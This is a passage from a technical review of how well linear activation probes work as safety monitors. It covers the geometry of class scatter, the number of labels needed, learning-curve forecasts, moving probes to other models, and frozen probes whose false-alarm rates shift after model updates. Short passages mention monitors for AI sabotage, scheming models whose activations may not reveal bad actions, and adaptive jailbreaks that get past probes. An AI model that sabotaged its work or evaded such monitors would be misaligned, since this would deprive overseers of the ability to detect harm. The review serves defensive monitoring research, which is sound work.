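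SNR = ½ (S + B/m) / √(1/(Pm) + O_b/m + O_a).

- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the true class means, divided by the squared radius of class a (a measure of its overall scatter).
- B, the bias, is positive if class b is more scattered than class a, and negative if it is less scattered.
- P, the participation ratio, measures the number of directions over which the scatter of class a is spread.
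- O_a and O_b measure how much of each class's scatter lies along the line between the means.

The factor ½ appears because the boundary lies halfway between the prototypes. A deployer that sets its own threshold can drop both this factor and the bias term.

As the number of examples m grows, the terms containing m shrink, but O_a remains. Averaging cannot remove scatter along the line between the classes, so the prototype classifier stays worse than the best linear classifier even with unlimited data. A probe that also uses the covariance can tilt its boundary to avoid some of this scatter.

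The formula leaves out one term, the overlap between the directions in which the two classes scatter. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025) include it in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. For two round clouds of equal size, their version contains the 4d/n term derived above. Without the overlap term, the noise would be half as large.

Sorscher and his co-authors conclude that high-dimensional scatter helps few-shot learning, whereas the formula for Dₙ gives a lower value in higher dimensions. The conclusions differ because they hold different quantities constant. If D is fixed, extra dimensions only add noise to the estimated means. If the total scatter is fixed, spreading it over more dimensions leaves less of it along δ, which raises D by more than enough to offset that noise.

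The theory has done well in tests. Sorscher and colleagues had a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 kinds of object distinguish pairs drawn from 1,000 new kinds. The prototype classifier was right 98.6% of the time with five training images per class and 92.0% with one, and the theory predicted the errors for individual pairs closely. It also predicted errors on recordings from 168 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. St-Yves and colleagues found the same agreement between predicted and actual errors in human brain scans, and *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) found it in neural networks that had to recognise abstract rules.

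Error rates can differ greatly between the two classes. For one pair of flowers, the network recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos. A probe could likewise have very different error rates on harmful and harmless requests if one group is much more scattered than the other.

These tests don't show that the theory saves labels, however. St-Yves and his co-authors estimated the geometry from 580 activity patterns per concept and used it to predict the performance of a classifier trained on five. That is a good way to explain an error rate, but a deployer wants to use a few labels to predict the performance of a probe trained on many. The tests also measured error rates at the midpoint between the classes, where an error in the assumed shape matters less than it does far into the tail.

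### Heavy tails

*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) extends this work to tasks with many classes and shows where the bell-curve assumption fails. The paper tests the extension on 36 vision, language and audio models. In the vision tests, a classifier had to assign each image to one of 1,000 categories by comparing the image's activations with the category averages. In the language tests, it had to identify a word from among 320.

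One of their experiments shows why a deployer shouldn't assume that activations scatter equally in every direction around their class mean. They rotated the scatter within each class in a random direction, leaving the class means and the total amount of scatter unchanged. In DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, mean accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. Nearly all the errors had come from scatter along the directions of the class means. A deployer that divided the distance between the means by the average spread would miss this and overestimate its probe's accuracy.

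Even with the measured scatter along those directions, the Gaussian theory overestimated accuracy on every model. The activations had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occurred more often than in a Gaussian of the same variance. The correction for this multiplies the scatter of all classes in a model by a single factor λ. With λ = 1.32 for DINOv3 and 1.12 for the language model Qwen3-32B, the predicted and measured accuracies of individual classes correlated at about 0.95.

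For example, dividing the deployer's separation of 3.5 by these factors reduces the detection rate with unlimited data from 88% to 63% or 79%, both of which would fail the requirement. But Avidan and colleagues fitted λ to the accuracies that the theory was supposed to predict, so a deployer would know λ only after measuring them. Across the 36 models, λ correlated at 0.90 with a direct measure of how heavy the tails were. This suggests that a deployer could estimate λ in advance, but someone would have to test this on new models, and on tasks with two classes and a strict false-alarm limit.

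The effect of heavy tails depends on the threshold. Suppose both classes of scores follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a bell curve, and the separation is again 3.5. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is 85%, compared with 88% for a bell curve. At 0.1%, it is 11% compared with 66%, because the deployer must set a much higher threshold to exclude harmless requests with extreme scores. A deployer can check for heavy tails with little effort by comparing the upper tail of its harmless scores with a bell curve. For a limit as strict as 0.1%, it should use the measured tail instead of the formula.

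### The Spectral Identifiability Principle

In *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, Huang (2025) proposes the Spectral Identifiability Principle, a check to make before relying on a probe. It tests whether there is enough data to find the directions the probe will use, rather than predicting a detection rate.

Let h be the activation vector of a random request. The check starts from the second-moment matrix Γ = E[hhᵀ]. (Huang calls Γ the "Fisher operator" but acknowledges that it is not the classical Fisher information.) The eigenvectors of Γ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the mean squared activation along one of them. The probe may use only the k directions with the largest eigenvalues, which span a subspace U. The eigengap, λₖ − λₖ₊₁, is the difference between the smallest of these k eigenvalues and the next one down.

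With n requests, the deployer obtains only an estimate Γ̂ of this matrix. Let Δ be the size of the error, meaning the largest amount by which Γ̂ − Γ can stretch a vector of length 1. If Δ is small compared with the eigengap, the leading directions of Γ̂ should be close to the true ones. If it is large, noise can push one of the unwanted directions into the top k. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a classical result on how eigenvectors respond to errors in a matrix, makes this precise. Huang uses it in the form

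sin Θ ≤ Δ/gap,

where Θ is the largest angle between the estimated and the true subspace.

This inequality is false. In two dimensions, let Γ have the eigenvalues 1 and 0 along two axes, and let Γ̂ have 0.49 and 0.51 along the same axes. The gap is 1 and Δ is 0.51, so the inequality limits the sine to 0.51. But the leading direction of Γ̂ is perpendicular to that of Γ, so the sine is 1. The standard version, with 2Δ/gap on the right, is correct. Huang's condition for a stable probe must therefore change from Δ < gap to Δ < gap/2.

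Turning a bound on angles into a bound on mistakes requires an assumption about how many requests lie close to the probe's boundary. Huang assumes that the share of requests whose score is within t of zero is at most Ctᵏ′, where C and k′ are constants (Huang writes κ for k′). With an exponent of 1, halving t halves the permitted share. If no activation vector is longer than B, a small rotation of the subspace changes each score by at most a multiple of BΔ/gap. Only requests with scores closer to zero than that can change sides, so the share that does is at most a constant times (BΔ/gap)ᵏ′.

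A concentration inequality for random matrices then gives the sample size. Apart from a condition that is usually easier to meet, it is enough to have

n ≥ (32V/gap²) ln(2d/α),

where V measures the variance of the matrix hhᵀ and α is the permitted chance of failure. Suppose the deployer rescales its activation vectors to length 1, the largest eigenvalue is 0.1 and the gap is 0.05. For 95% confidence in 4,096 dimensions the formula gives about 14,000 requests. With a gap of 0.005 it gives 1.4 million. The formula already aims for an error of at most half the gap, so the missing factor of 2 does not change the sample-size condition.

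In practice the deployer knows neither Γ nor Δ. Huang suggests splitting the data into two halves, computing the matrix for each, and estimating Δ as half the size of their difference. Halving the difference compensates for the extra noise from computing each matrix on only half the data. The deployer passes if this estimate is smaller than the measured gap. For heavy-tailed data, Huang recommends limiting extreme values before computing the matrix.

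Huang tested the principle only on synthetic data, drawn from Gaussian and Student-t distributions in samples of 100 to 1,000. The angle between the subspaces always stayed within the claimed bound, which fails only for particular patterns of error. The probe became unreliable when the sample fell below about 500, as the estimation error approached the gap. For the heavy-tailed data, the best results came from limiting values at a quantile between 0.51 and 0.53. A practitioner who followed the paper's guide would search only between 0.80 and 0.98 and miss this optimum. Huang did not test the method on a real neural network, but believes it could be applied directly to models such as BERT and ResNet.

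A larger difficulty is that a pass doesn't show that the fitted probe will perform well. The theorem only compares it with the best probe in the subspace U, which may itself perform poorly. The theorem also assumes that the fitted probe has the best probe's weights within U, so it leaves out the error from learning those weights from labels.

Suppose the deployer's activations have variance 1 in most directions, a separation of 3.5 between harmful and harmless requests, and variance 10 along a direction that reflects only the length of the request. Half of the sample is harmful, and the overall mean is zero. The largest eigenvalue is 10, for length, and the next is about 4.1, for harm. A deployer that keeps only the leading direction has an eigenvalue gap of 5.9 and will pass easily with enough data. Its probe will reliably agree with the best probe in that subspace, but that best probe detects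 harm no better than chance.

Keeping two directions would work here only because half of the sample is harmful. If one request in a thousand is harmful, as in ordinary traffic, the eigenvalue for harm falls to about 1.01, compared with 1 for thousands of irrelevant directions. The deployer needs labels both to balance the sample and to find out which directions matter.

A check that keeps only the directions in which activations vary most can discard the information a probe needs. Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction was on average 82 degrees from the direction in which harmless activations varied most. Scoring requests along that direction of greatest variation gave an AUROC of 0.665 and caught less than 5% of harmful requests on every model. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover a property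 almost perfectly even when the property accounts for little of the variation. In the paper's simulation, the properties accounted for only about 20% of the variance of a wide network with random weights, yet a linear probe could recover them.

### Why labels are indispensable

Replacing Γ with a better matrix would not fix the weakness of Huang's check, because no calculation that ignores the labels can guarantee a probe's accuracy. Suppose someone claims to have a calculation that takes only the activations as input and, for the deployer's model, returns a guaranteed detection rate of 80% at 1% false alarms.

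If each request's label is replaced at random by tossing a fair coin, the activations don't change, so the calculation returns the same guarantee. But the new labels are unrelated to the activations, so whatever probe the deployer fits, a threshold that flags 1% of the requests labelled harmless will also flag about 1% of new requests labelled harmful. The guarantee is false for these labels. Since the calculation doesn't depend on the labels, it can't be a guarantee for the real ones either.

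Labels for harm are not assigned at random, and models learn to represent distinctions that matter in their training data. This is a good reason to expect that a probe for harm will work, and it can be combined with a label-free calculation. One could assume, for example, that harmful and harmless requests differ mainly along the ten leading directions. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, and checking it requires labeled requests.

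Label-free measurements do not give D, but they make a small number of labels more informative. They provide the covariance matrix, the tails of the harmless scores and the number k, which determines how hard a given separation is to learn. They also show whether the activations have changed since an earlier measurement.

Coin-toss labels can also test any proposed prediction method, because a sound method should predict chance performance for them. The most obvious way of estimating D fails this test. Suppose the deployer has 1,000 labelled requests and computes the squared distance between the two class means. Noise alone adds 4d/n, or about 16.4, to that squared distance. With coin-toss labels, the deployer would therefore measure a separation of about 4.0 and predict a detection rate of 96%. With the real labels and a true separation of 3.5, it would measure about 5.4 and predict 99.9%,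 but the probe fitted to those labels catches 49%.

### Estimating the separation without a good probe

When the covariance is known, the deployer can correct the squared distance by subtracting 4d/n. Alternatively, the deployer can compute the difference between the class means separately on two halves of the data and multiply the results together. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) describes a measure based on this idea, developed for brain imaging, that gives an unbiased estimate of D².

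But to estimate D this way, the deployer has to compute the difference between the class means, which is itself a linear probe. If estimating D amounted to training a probe, the deployer might as well train one and test it.

The two tasks use the same labels but need different numbers of them. To build a good probe, the deployer has to get all 4,096 weights roughly right. To estimate D², it needs only one number, and most of the errors in the weights cancel when it adds them up. After the subtraction, the estimate has the variance

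16D²/n + 32d/n².

With 1,000 labels and a true separation of 3.5, the estimate of D² has a standard error of 0.57, compared with a true value of 12.25. Putting the estimate, plus or minus two standard errors, into the formula for Dₙ gives a predicted detection rate between 78% and 87% for a probe trained on 10,000 labels. A probe trained on only the 1,000 labels has a detection rate of only 49%. The deployer can therefore use those labels to learn a good deal about the probe it would get from ten times as many.

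With 200 labels, the corresponding range is 61% to 94%, which is enough to rule out a very poor layer but not to approve a good one. With 1,300 labels, the estimate would justify 95% confidence that the larger probe reaches 80%, but only in about half of samples, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it.

Kong and Valiant prove that this advantage holds generally when the activations have equal variance in all directions or a known covariance. A number of labels proportional to √d is then enough to estimate how much of the variation in the labels the best linear function can explain. Learning that function takes a number proportional to d. For the deployer, √d is 64 and d is 4,096. Kong and Valiant recommend the method for deciding which data to collect, and suggest that a seller could give a buyer a sample too small to train on but large enough to show that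 the full dataset is worth having.

They also prove that one can't do much better. In the equal-variance setting, with fewer than some constant times √d labels, no method can reliably tell whether the labels are almost entirely predictable or pure noise. The deployer's formula is also unreliable with few labels. At 64 labels, the standard error of D² is 5.9, about half the true value.

Kong and Valiant's guarantee for classifiers needs stronger assumptions than their guarantee for explained variation. It assumes that the activations form a single Gaussian cloud, that the probability of a label follows a logistic curve across the cloud, and that the two classes are equally common. A deployer can meet the last condition by sampling equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but two well-separated groups of activations do not form a single Gaussian cloud. The theorem therefore supports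 the approach but does not certify the deployer's figures.

The task is harder when the covariance is unknown. If the variances are bounded and the best weights are not too large, fewer than d labels can still be enough for an estimate, although the number needed approaches d as the required precision increases. Kong and Valiant prove that without such limits, a perfect linear rule can depend on directions with so little variance that no method can reliably distinguish it from noise with fewer than a constant times d labels. A deployer with that many labels has nearly enough to train the probe.

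## Forecasting from learning curves, other models and other data

The geometric predictions assume a particular shape for the activations. A deployer can avoid that assumption by forecasting from how probes have performed on small samples of its own data, on other models, or on other kinds of data. The track record of such forecasts is much stronger evidence if someone recorded them before the results came in.

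### Extrapolating from a pilot

Suppose the deployer has labelled 1,000 requests for training and another 1,000 for testing, half of each set harmful, and wants to know how a probe trained on 10,000 would perform. It fits probes on random subsets of 250, 500 and 1,000 training requests, drawing several subsets at the smaller sizes, and measures every probe on the same test requests. It then fits a curve to the results, commonly

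probe error = a + b/nᶜ,

where n is the number of labels, a is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, and b and c describe the size of the rest and how fast it falls. If a is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Estimating a is the hard part, because nearly all of the error in a small pilot comes from having few labels, so very different values of a fit the results about equally well. The table shows how far off a forecast can be. Its forecasts are for the earlier example, with a true separation of 3.5 in 4,096 dimensions, and come from extending a straight line through the exact errors at 500 and 1,000 labels. The detection rates are for a 1% false-alarm rate.

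| Labels | Predicted probe error | Actual probe error | Predicted detection | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 64% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 88% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 98% | 88% |

The line's forecast is almost exact at twice the size of the pilot and five points too high at ten times. At a hundred times, it predicts a nearly perfect probe, although no probe on these activations can detect more than 88%.

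One way to check the method is to hide the largest pilot result and predict it from the smaller ones. A line through the errors at 250 and 500 labels predicts an error of 0.059 at 1,000, slightly above the actual 0.053. At 10,000 labels, however, the method underestimates the error. A good prediction over one doubling of the labels is therefore only weak support for a prediction over three or four.

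The pilot's results are also noisy. With 500 harmful test requests, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and extrapolation magnifies this error. The deployer should repeat the whole calculation for many random draws, with and without the constant a, and report the range of predictions. Even that range will be too narrow, because subsets of the same 1,000 requests overlap and therefore give more similar results than fresh samples would.

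If theory could supply the exponent c, we would not have to estimate it from the pilot. *Theoretical predictions on the sample efficiency of training policies and activation monitors*, a LessWrong post, looks for such a rate for monitors that detect an AI deliberately sabotaging its work. It starts from the VC dimension, which gives a rate at which the error should fall as labelled examples accumulate. But when the author tested this on a linear boundary, the error fell at a different rate, which the post adopts as the best guess for models trained by gradient descent. As in the margin bounds, a clear gap between the two classes should remove the dependence on the dimension.

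The post also gives reasons why real monitors might need fewer or more examples than this. A few examples might be enough if a model represents its intention to sabotage very clearly. More might be needed because reviewers would probably label many honest mistakes as sabotage, and because the activations of a model that schemes all the time may look no different during bad actions than during good ones. These are untested hypotheses with no numbers attached, so a deployer can't use them to correct a forecast.

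In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied a similar problem, in which harmless examples are plentiful but true cases are rare. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty with between one and ten positive examples. On average, adding many negative examples worked better than keeping the classes balanced. Having a language model write variations of the positive examples could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, though too many variations made the probe worse. Probes on larger models needed fewer positive examples.

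The benefit of extra negatives is expected for a difference-of-means probe. When the classes are balanced, each class mean contributes half of the noise variance in the probe's weights, so adding thousands of harmless requests removes almost half of the variance, about as much as doubling both classes would. A deployer with few harmful requests should therefore run its pilot with the same large set of harmless requests that it will use for the final probe, and plot the curve against the number of harmful ones. The experiments compared finished probes, so they show how to divide a small number of labels between the classes but don't provide a tested forecast of the resulting performance.

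### Predicting the result of a test

A deployer that wants a certificate also has to predict whether the probe will pass its test, because a probe can meet the requirement and still fail. As the exact binomial calculation showed, 83 or fewer false alarms in 10,000 harmless requests establish a rate below 1%. A probe with a true rate of 0.8% meets the requirement but would pass only about two times in three. At 0.6%, it would pass almost every time.

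*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* studies when one AI agent can skip another's message, and it records such predictions in unusual detail. Its monitor uses the agent's confidence in its answer, not its activations, and passes if a statistical test shows that at most 5% of the skipped messages would have changed the answer. The AUROC here measures how well low confidence identifies the answers that a skipped message would have changed.

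The researchers chose an AUROC of 0.80 as the threshold between passes and failures after seeing results for 26 multiple-choice settings, each a combination of models, benchmark and type of message. Random samples of 100, 200 and 400 questions fell on the correct side of this threshold 88%, 91% and 92% of the time. The researchers had fixed the sampling procedure in advance, but they based the threshold on the same outcomes it was supposed to predict. The percentages therefore show that a small sample can stand in for a larger one, but not that the threshold would work on new settings.

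Most of the errors were near the pass threshold. In one setting that failed the test, the AUROC was typically 0.83 in samples of the pilot questions but 0.74 on a separate set of questions, so the rule was right in only 14.5% of draws. A larger sample of the pilot questions would not have fixed this, because the two sets differed.

The researchers then applied the line to five new settings, and it gave the correct result for four. It wrongly predicted a pass for the fifth, which had an AUROC of exactly 0.800. Predicting a pass every time would have been correct for three, so this record is short and not very impressive. The paper's main text reports one miss in ten, but five of those ten settings had finished before the researchers fixed the line. For those five, the only advance prediction was the looser pattern in the draft mentioned earlier.

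A simulation of the planned test did better. For each setting, the researchers drew artificial confidence scores from two bell curves, matching the measured AUROC and share of changed answers, and applied the test to them. They repeated this 2,000 times to estimate the chance of passing. The simulation reproduced the outcomes of 28 earlier settings and then correctly predicted two new failures, including the one the simple rule missed. A single AUROC cutoff cannot work everywhere because the AUROC needed for an even chance of passing ranged from 0.63 to 0.996, depending on how often messages changed the answer and how many questions the test included. For an even chance, the setting with an AUROC of 0.800 would have needed either an AUROC of about 0.885 with its 448 test questions or about 880 questions with the AUROC it had.

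The researchers also used the simulation to choose a new task. They fixed a selection rule before seeing any output, then ran a pilot of 400 questions in each of eight candidate settings. The rule selected SQuAD, a benchmark on which the model answers questions from a passage, and the simulation gave it a 97.5% chance of passing with 2,000 test questions. SQuAD did pass, but the researchers point out that 97.5% was too high, because the best of eight pilots was probably a lucky one. The pilot's AUROC was 0.836, and on 1,000 later questions it was 0.811. With the later figures, the simulation gives a 75% chance. A more conservative calculation from the pilot gave only 8%, so the 97.5% figure alone did not show how uncertain the forecast was.

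The deployer can copy the method but not the 0.80 threshold, because its own requirement means an AUROC of about 0.987, before any allowance for chance variation in the test. It can simulate the planned test with the separation measured in its pilot, then repeat the simulation with the lowest plausible separation. If the chance of passing falls from 90% to 20%, it needs a larger pilot.

### Evidence from other models

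A deployer with a good probe on one model might hope to move it to another without new labels. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried this with safety probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. They prove that if two models always give the same output scores, under mild conditions their final-layer activations differ only by a linear map and a shift. Two real models never agree exactly, so the theorem is a reason to try a linear map but does not guarantee it will work.

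Their method starts with a bank of 11 probes on the first model and keeps only the directions in activation space that the bank uses. They run the same unlabelled texts through both models and fit a linear map between the second model's activations and those directions. The old probes can then score the new model's activations. On Mistral-7B, which is from a different model family, the transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity. On both tasks, transferred probes matched or beat probes trained from scratch on the new model with 500 labels. But for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the AUROC fell from 0.97 on the original model to 0.67.

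Before moving probes to a second model, a deployer would want to know which ones will still work. Lee and Kondor propose a coverage score called the in-span fraction, the share of a probe's direction that lies in the span of the directions used by the bank. Calculating it requires labels on the first model but none on the second. The table gives their results for three concepts they left out of an eight-probe bank.

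| Concept | Coverage score | AUROC on Mistral, using the bank's directions | AUROC on Mistral, using all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | 0.014 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Harmful content overall | 0.124 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The low AUROCs in the third column are unsurprising, because restricting the transfer to the bank's directions discards most of a probe whose direction lies almost entirely outside them. In a further experiment, Lee and Kondor left 13 concepts out of the bank one at a time and found that this kind of transfer varied smoothly with the coverage score.

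The last column casts more doubt on the score as a forecast. When Lee and Kondor mapped the complete activations instead, all three probes transferred despite their low scores, and the one with the lowest score did best. Lee and Kondor count such cases as silent failures because no measurement made without labels supported the transfer. With the full bank, 5 of 21 concepts were silent failures. But all five had AUROCs of at least 0.75 when tested with labels on the new models, so it seems odd to call them failures, although a deployer without labels could not have known that the probes worked.

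A high score doesn't guarantee good performance either. The jailbreak probe belonged to the 11-probe bank, so the bank completely covered its direction, yet the probe still lost most of its accuracy on Mistral. Lee and Kondor say that a low score is informative but not a perfect predictor. Their theory predicts which transfers through the bank should be worse, but it doesn't give an AUROC that a later test could contradict.

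Before moving a probe to a new model or training a new one, a deployer might ask whether the new model contains a readable signal. Carmichael (2026) measured this for 26 models in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*. The probe had to find tokens on which the model's prediction was worse than its confidence suggested, a property unrelated to harm.

To build the labels, Carmichael computes the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. A regression then estimates this loss from the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the activation vector. Carmichael trains the linear probe to predict whether the actual loss is above or below that estimate. The probe's score is the rank correlation between its output and the loss, controlling for the same two quantities.

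Controlling for confidence reduced the correlation by 60% on average across 14 models. On GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it fell from 0.51 to 0.29. Most of what the probes seemed to find inside the models was therefore already available from the models' outputs.

Carmichael used several other controls to check the remaining signal:

- Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.014 on GPT-2, compared with 0.292 for the real probe, and untrained probes with random weights scored close to zero.
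- A small neural network that predicted the loss from the final layer accounted for about half of the signal on GPT-2's best layer. The rest was only readable from the middle of the model.
- On models with a weak signal, Carmichael tried every layer, non-linear probes and more training data. None of them raised the signal to the level of the other models.

The best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models in eight sizes trained on the same text with the same general recipe. Six of the sizes scored between 0.21 and 0.38, but the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters scored about 0.10. Both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, while a model between them in size, with a different layout, scored 0.25. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had scored 0.31 early in training. Its score then fell even as it became better at predicting text, so a developer could not have noticed the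 drop from the usual measures of progress.

Carmichael concludes that the layout decides whether training preserves the signal, but the statistical support is weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.036 suggests. The paper bases that value on this pair having the largest gap in scores of the 28 ways to choose two of the eight sizes, but the two lowest scores will always give the largest gap. A better measure is the probability that the two weakest models would share a layout by chance. This is about 7%, because only two of the 28 pairs have the same numbers of layers and heads. A second 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a deduplicated version of the text, was just as weak, so the result for that size is probably not an accident of one training run.

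A deployer can't use the layout to predict the signal in a different family. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 32 heads and scored 0.09, but Pythia models with the same layer and head counts scored above 0.20. Mistral 7B, which also matches Llama 3.1 8B in the size of its activation vectors, scored 0.31. Other developers had trained these models with different recipes, so Carmichael's comparison can't show which part of a recipe matters. Carmichael found all the weak models by measuring them and didn't test a prediction for a new model.

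The results also give reason for caution about forecasts that extend a curve from small models to larger ones, as Wu and Wei's do. The smallest Llama model in the study, with about a billion parameters, scored 0.29, and the next one up scored 0.09. A curve fitted to small models would give no indication of such a drop. It is not known whether probes for harmful requests fail on the same models. Carmichael suggests applying the same controls to other targets, and a deployer could do this on the finished model with a modest number of labels.

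### Evidence from other data

A probe will be used on requests unlike those in its training set, even on the model it was made for. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for warning signs measurable on the original data alone. They worked with image classifiers, whose activations form one cloud per class, and found two useful measurements. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions of variation within the clouds that matter for telling them apart. The effective utility, a number between 0 and 1, is low if the network has squeezed its clouds together more than separating them required.

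Low-dimensional clouds are easier to separate, but Chou and his co-authors found that they predicted worse performance on new classes. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, until all had a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze the networks and fitted new linear probes to recognise the classes of a different dataset, such as CIFAR-100. Networks with a low effective dimension and utility did worse at this, while test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only weakly related to the result. They attribute the worse performance to these networks having specialised too much in the original ten classes.

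The team then turned these correlations from finished experiments into a rule for choosing between two versions of an architecture, which was to prefer the one with the higher effective dimension and utility. They applied it to 20 image-recognition architectures trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. Each architecture has an older version and a newer one, and the newer one always has higher ImageNet accuracy. Over nine new datasets, the rule chose the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

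This was a real prediction, because the direction of the rule came from the CIFAR-10 networks. But a count from the published results makes it less impressive. The rule selected a version for 14 of the architectures listed, and for 13 of them it selected the older one. Always choosing the older version, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The geometric measurements added seven correct choices, all for a single architecture. For the largest model, a vision transformer, the rule was right on only one of nine datasets.

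The best predictor also depends on the kind of shift. Chou and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images, for example with added noise or changed brightness, while keeping the same classes and the networks' original classifiers. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor in this case, although not a perfect one. The hypothetical deployer's situation is closer to this case, since its requests will change but it will still use the same probe to sort them into harmful and harmless. The deployer would do better to rely on a good test than on these geometric measurements.

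A test on the original data may not show how well a probe will do on new data. McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations had a high AUROC in development but caught fewer than half of the cases on new datasets. As the earlier calculation showed, the strict false-alarm limit could explain most of that shortfall, and the development results alone don't show how much the new data contributed. To separate the two effects, the deployer would have to measure the detection rate on the development data and the new data at the same false-alarm rate.

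Before testing their probes for Gemini, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues decided which kinds of data to keep out of training. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and set the alarm thresholds using only short prompts. Long prompts, existing jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks appeared only in the final test. This design can show how a probe performs under a shift in data that its developers anticipated, but it doesn't forecast how much performance will drop.

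The existing types of probe had serious problems with long prompts. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on them. The team's alternative, MultiMax, did better on long prompts than the earlier designs. It uses the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average, so a short harmful passage still counts in a long prompt.

A deployer could have foreseen some of this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 4 units higher per token than ordinary text, and the probe averages over all tokens. The passage raises the average by 2 units in a 100-token request but by only 0.02 units in a 10,000-token request, which is too small a change for any threshold to detect reliably.

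Taking the maximum removes this problem but makes false alarms more common on long requests. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, 0.1% of harmless requests with 100 tokens will cause a false alarm, compared with 9.5% of those with 10,000 tokens. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. The deployer can measure the false-alarm rate on long requests from its ordinary traffic, without needing any examples of long attacks.

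A deployer can easily plan for changes in length because it knows how long its requests are. Attackers who adapt to the monitor are much harder to predict because a pilot can't include prompts they will write only after seeing which ones the probe blocks. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of such adaptive attacks.

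## Predicting whether a monitor survives further training of the model

The certificate in the earlier example expires at any change to the model's weights because the deployer has promised a detection rate and a false-alarm rate at one threshold. Both rates can change a great deal after an update, even though the probe often still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before.

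### How an update moves the operating point

In this example, a frozen probe exactly meets the deployer's requirements. Measured in standard deviations of the harmless scores, the harmless scores have mean 0, the harmful scores have mean 3.17, and the threshold is 2.326. If an update raises or lowers every score by the same amount, all requests keep their order and the AUROC stays at 0.987. The table gives the calculated rates at the old threshold, again assuming that the scores follow bell curves.

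| Change in every score | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.987 | 0.04% | 44% |
| −0.5 | 0.987 | 0.24% | 63% |
| None | 0.987 | 1% | 80% |
| +0.5 | 0.987 | 3.4% | 91% |
| +1 | 0.987 | 9.2% | 97% |

With a million requests a day, an upward shift of half a standard deviation raises false alarms from about 10,000 to about 34,000, which the deployer's reviewers would soon notice. A downward shift of the same size is more dangerous because the probe misses 37% of harmful requests instead of 20%, while the reviewers get fewer false alarms, which looks like an improvement.

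An update can also change how widely the scores spread. If the mean harmless score moves by m and the spread grows by a factor s, the new false-alarm rate is

1 − Φ((2.326 − m)/s).

A spread 20% wider raises the rate to 2.6% even if the mean stays where it was.

### Frozen probes on 16 real updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much real updates change these rates. They trained linear probes on the old version of a model to detect harmful prompts, set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the unchanged probe and threshold to the new version. They counted a threshold as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved.

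The study covers 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the first phase, six updates turned a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions, and a seventh replaced the base model Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating two of these seven on a second set of prompts brought the first phase to nine cases. The second phase added nine updates, eight of them to models that already followed instructions. Shire and Kim fixed the rule for choosing these nine updates before they had any second-phase results.

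The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine first-phase cases and two of the nine second-phase cases. It fell by more than half in one other second-phase case. The table shows seven of the 18 cases.

| Update | False-alarm rate multiplied by | Detection before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
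| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The multipliers are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts. In the worst case, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so a deployer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the change. Shire and Kim applied criteria from a benchmark by Duan, which flag a probe if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. These criteria flagged none of the 18 cases, not even the one in which detection halved.

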